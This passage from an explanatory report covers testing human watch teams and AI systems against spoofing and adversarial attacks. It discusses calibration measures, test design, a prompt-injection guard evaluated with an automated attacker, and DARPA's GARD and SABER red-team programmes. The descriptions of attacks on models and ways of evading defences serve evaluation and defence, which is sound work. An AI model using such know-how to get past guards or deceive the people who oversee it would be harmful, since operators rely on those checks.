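The small effects may not carry over to the watch officer. Hospital staff met roughly one lure a month, alone and in the middle of other work. Checking tracks is part of the officer's job, the officer has radar to check them against, and the centre can make the whole watch attend a debriefing, including those who weren't fooled. Drills might therefore work better for the watch, but nobody has shown this in a trial of similar size. The lesson about varying difficulty carries over more surely. A watch that catches a five-kilometre jump in March and misses a slow drift in April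 hasn't necessarily become worse, because the drift is harder to spot.

### Weighing rival explanations

A structured method makes the officer compare several explanations before choosing one. The best-known method, analysis of competing hypotheses, comes from US intelligence work. The analyst lists the explanations and the evidence, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well does not help the analyst choose.

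Suppose AIS and radar disagree about the ship near the closed area. The percentages in the middle rows are the officer's estimates of how often each observation would occur under each explanation.

| | Faulty receiver | Spoofing across the area | Crew falsifying its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance at the start | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| AIS and radar disagree by 3 km | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nearby ships' positions look normal | 95% | 10% | 95% |
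| The AIS track is smooth and plausible | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance after all three observations | 48.6% | 2.8% | 48.6% |

The last row comes from multiplying down each column and scaling the results to add up to 100%, which assumes that the observations are independent under each explanation. An officer who asked only whether the evidence fitted a faulty receiver would find that two of the three observations did. Comparing the explanations shows that falsification by the crew is now just as likely, and suggests looking next for evidence that separates the two, such as similar episodes on the ship's earlier voyages.

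Used this way, the method should help officers tell attacks from faults, because evidence can lower the estimated chance of an attack as well as raise it. But the result depends on the officer's estimates and on whether the list includes the right explanation. An attacker who knows the procedure can also supply evidence for a harmless explanation. The method has not been tested on the scale of inoculation or phishing training, so the size and duration of any benefit to a watch officer are uncertain. A fair trial would teach the method to half the officers and test all of them on a mix of faults and attacks under the usual time pressure.

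### Asking people what they know

To find out whether these measures work, a centre has to measure what the officer believes during an attack. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, sorts the methods into three types. Observers can infer awareness from behaviour, people can rate their own awareness, or testers can ask questions and compare the answers with the truth. Behaviour alone is a poor guide because performance doesn't always match awareness.

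In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the tester stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks about the situation at that moment. The tester might ask a watch officer where the ship is, whether it is allowed to be there, and where it will be in 20 minutes, one question for each level of awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that the right questions depend on the operator's goals and decisions. Stopping the work is disruptive, but McGuinness considers the answers the most direct evidence of what a person knows.

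When a test includes an attack, the tester has to score answers against the ship's true position, because an officer who repeats a spoofed position from the display would otherwise get full marks. The questions also mustn't give the attack away, as "Is the AIS position false?" would make almost anyone look again.

In McGuinness's method, people mark statements true or false and rate their confidence in each answer from very low to very high. He tried it in February 2003, during a two-week multinational exercise about a fictional crisis. Every two hours, 58 players in five countries judged five statements. Across the exercise, half the statements were true. Outsiders first tried to guess the answers from the wording alone, so that the testers could rewrite any statement whose wording revealed the answer.

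All five national teams were right about 71% of the time, but one was readier than the others to answer "true". It accepted 81% of the true statements, while the others averaged 68%, but it also accepted 45% of the false ones, the highest rate of any team. Looking only at the true statements would make it seem to know more than the others.

The confidence ratings give a second measure:

bias = mean confidence − share of answers that were right

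A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. All the teams scored as underconfident, from about −0.07 to −0.26. Part of this underconfidence is probably an artefact of the scale. Someone who guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so confidence in an answer should never be below 50%. The team with a score of −0.26 had a mean confidence of roughly 45%, which suggests that the conversion from words to numbers started too low. A scale from 50% to 100% would avoid this.

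### Before, during and after an attack

Suppose two watch teams each judge 40 statements before an attack on the AIS feed, 40 during it and 40 afterwards. The statements include "The ship is inside the closed area" and "The ship will reach the boundary within 20 minutes". Both teams are right equally often in every period.

| Period | Accuracy of both teams | Doubtful team: mean confidence | Doubtful team: bias | Certain team: mean confidence | Certain team: bias |
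|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 88% | −2 points | 88% | −2 points |
| During | 60% | 62% | +2 points | 90% | +30 points |
| After | 85% | 70% | −15 points | 88% | +3 points |

The attack lowers both teams' accuracy by 30 points. The doubtful team's confidence also falls, so its doubt is justified and gives it a reason to check before acting. The certain team becomes slightly more confident, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. If the officer needs 75% confidence to send the patrol boat, as in the earlier example, the certain team would typically send it even when the reported position is false.

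After the attack, the doubtful team is right 85% of the time again, but it is only 70% confident, so it would still keep the boat in harbour. A test that ended with the attack would miss this. The certain team looks fully recovered, although it may never have noticed the attack.

Mean confidence can also hide a dangerous pattern, in which a team is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. During the attack, the doubtful team gets 24 statements right and 16 wrong. Its mean of 62% could come from 70% confidence in the right answers and 50% in the wrong ones. It could equally come from 54% in the right answers and 74% in the wrong ones, which would mean the team trusts what the attacker has falsified. Testers should therefore report confidence in right and wrong answers separately. McGuinness planned a similar analysis, which treats judging whether one's own answer was right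 as a separate detection task.

With only forty statements, chance alone could also easily move an accuracy of 60% by 15 points either way. One player would need about 16 hours to answer them at the pace of the 2003 exercise, and an attack might be over in one hour. Testers would have to combine results from many teams or repeated attacks.

### What a sound test needs

Every test needs trials without an attack, and some of those should contain ordinary faults. Lanigan's experiment had no attack-free trials, and none appear in the published account of the NATO exercise with the fabricated video. Suppose a team faces 30 attacks, 30 faults and 30 normal watches, and reports an attack during 24 of the attacks, 21 of the faults and 2 of the normal watches. Its sensitivity (d′) is 2.3 for distinguishing attacks from normal watches, which is very good, but only 0.3 for distinguishing attacks from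 faults. The team can tell when something is wrong, but it can barely tell whether an attacker caused it.

The attacker has to adapt to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined whether thirteen published defences for image classifiers and similar models had been tested adequately. For each defence, the researchers looked for a likely weakness in its paper and source code, then built an attack for that defence.

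*WARD* (2026) tests a guard against prompt injection in web pages. In one test, an automated attacker called A3T tries to get past the guard, with varying numbers of attempts. In another, which covers 1,700 samples from 13 datasets, attacks rarely succeeded against the guard, while several older defences did badly. However, A3T appears to have also helped train the guard, so an attacker that played no part in training would be a harder test.

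In tests with people, both the attacker and the team being tested learn as they go. The attacker should be able to change methods between runs, and testers should vary the order of attacks, faults and normal watches so that they don't mistake the effect of practice for that of a new display.

The test should also measure the officer and the assistant each working alone. Otherwise a team that does better than its compromised assistant could look like a success even if the officer would have done better alone, as in an earlier example.

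Testers need more than one measure of recovery time. They can record how long a team takes to notice the attack, to stop using the bad source, to regain its normal accuracy and to regain its normal calibration. The National Academies committee described a method by Gorman and colleagues that tracks both the people and the machines in a simulated team before, during and after a disturbance. The committee called the method promising but said it needed more research, and found little guidance on testing human-AI teams at the limits of what the AI can do. It also warned that people may have the added work of watching the AI for signs of attack, so a test should measure how this affects their other work.

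To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 80%, testers need about 80 independent attacked trials with the new training and 80 without it. Most of the attack experiments described in earlier sections had about 30 people.

### What DARPA has tested

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two programmes on attacks against AI. One of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences for machine-learning models and better ways to test them. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and tests often used simple measures that might have little to do with security.

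GARD's researchers published their test tools. Armory is a virtual testbed that runs defences against known attacks and lets the tester change the scenario. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that predates the programme. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study printed patches that fool object detectors. Google Research added a set of defences with known faults so that developers could practise finding the faults. DARPA (2021) explained that developers often expected a defence to work against many attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

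The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office received some of its tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). These tools test models but don't measure whether a person who sees a false label believes it.

The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), takes the tests into the field. DARPA's *SABER* says that attacks on AI had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, which left the risks largely unknown. The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack an autonomous ground vehicle and then an autonomous drone. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says that earlier work focused too much on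 the model. The red team can also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out four experiments for each machine over nine months. The main score is

red team effectiveness = 1 ÷ (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

where *P* is the machine's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. If an attack slows the ground vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, *P* is 0.6. With equal weights and *T* and *C* both at 0.5, the score is about 1.9.

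The programme aims to raise the score by 40% between the first and fourth experiments. In this example, the red team could do that by cutting *T* and *C* to about 0.27 without slowing the vehicle any further, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more damaging attack. For the drone, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the performance under attack. That would lower the score when more missions failed, so Bastian presumably meant the success rate.

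The plan includes people, but their role is unclear. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team's effectiveness will depend partly on degrading the decisions of a human "on-the-loop", meaning someone who supervises the machine and can step in. Yet the measures in Bastian's slides cover only the vehicle's speed and the drone's success or failure, not the supervisor's accuracy or confidence, or how long the human and the machine take to recover.

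The design is otherwise strong. It compares performance with and without attacks, varies how much the red team knows about its target and how noticeable the attacks are, and lets the red team learn from earlier results. The only defence it includes is feedback to the teams whose machines are attacked. It also excludes language models, so the results would be of little use for judging an assistant that reads patrol reports.

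DARPA doesn't appear to have published any SABER results, and researchers need its approval before they publish their own. The work is also recent. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract that includes field tests.
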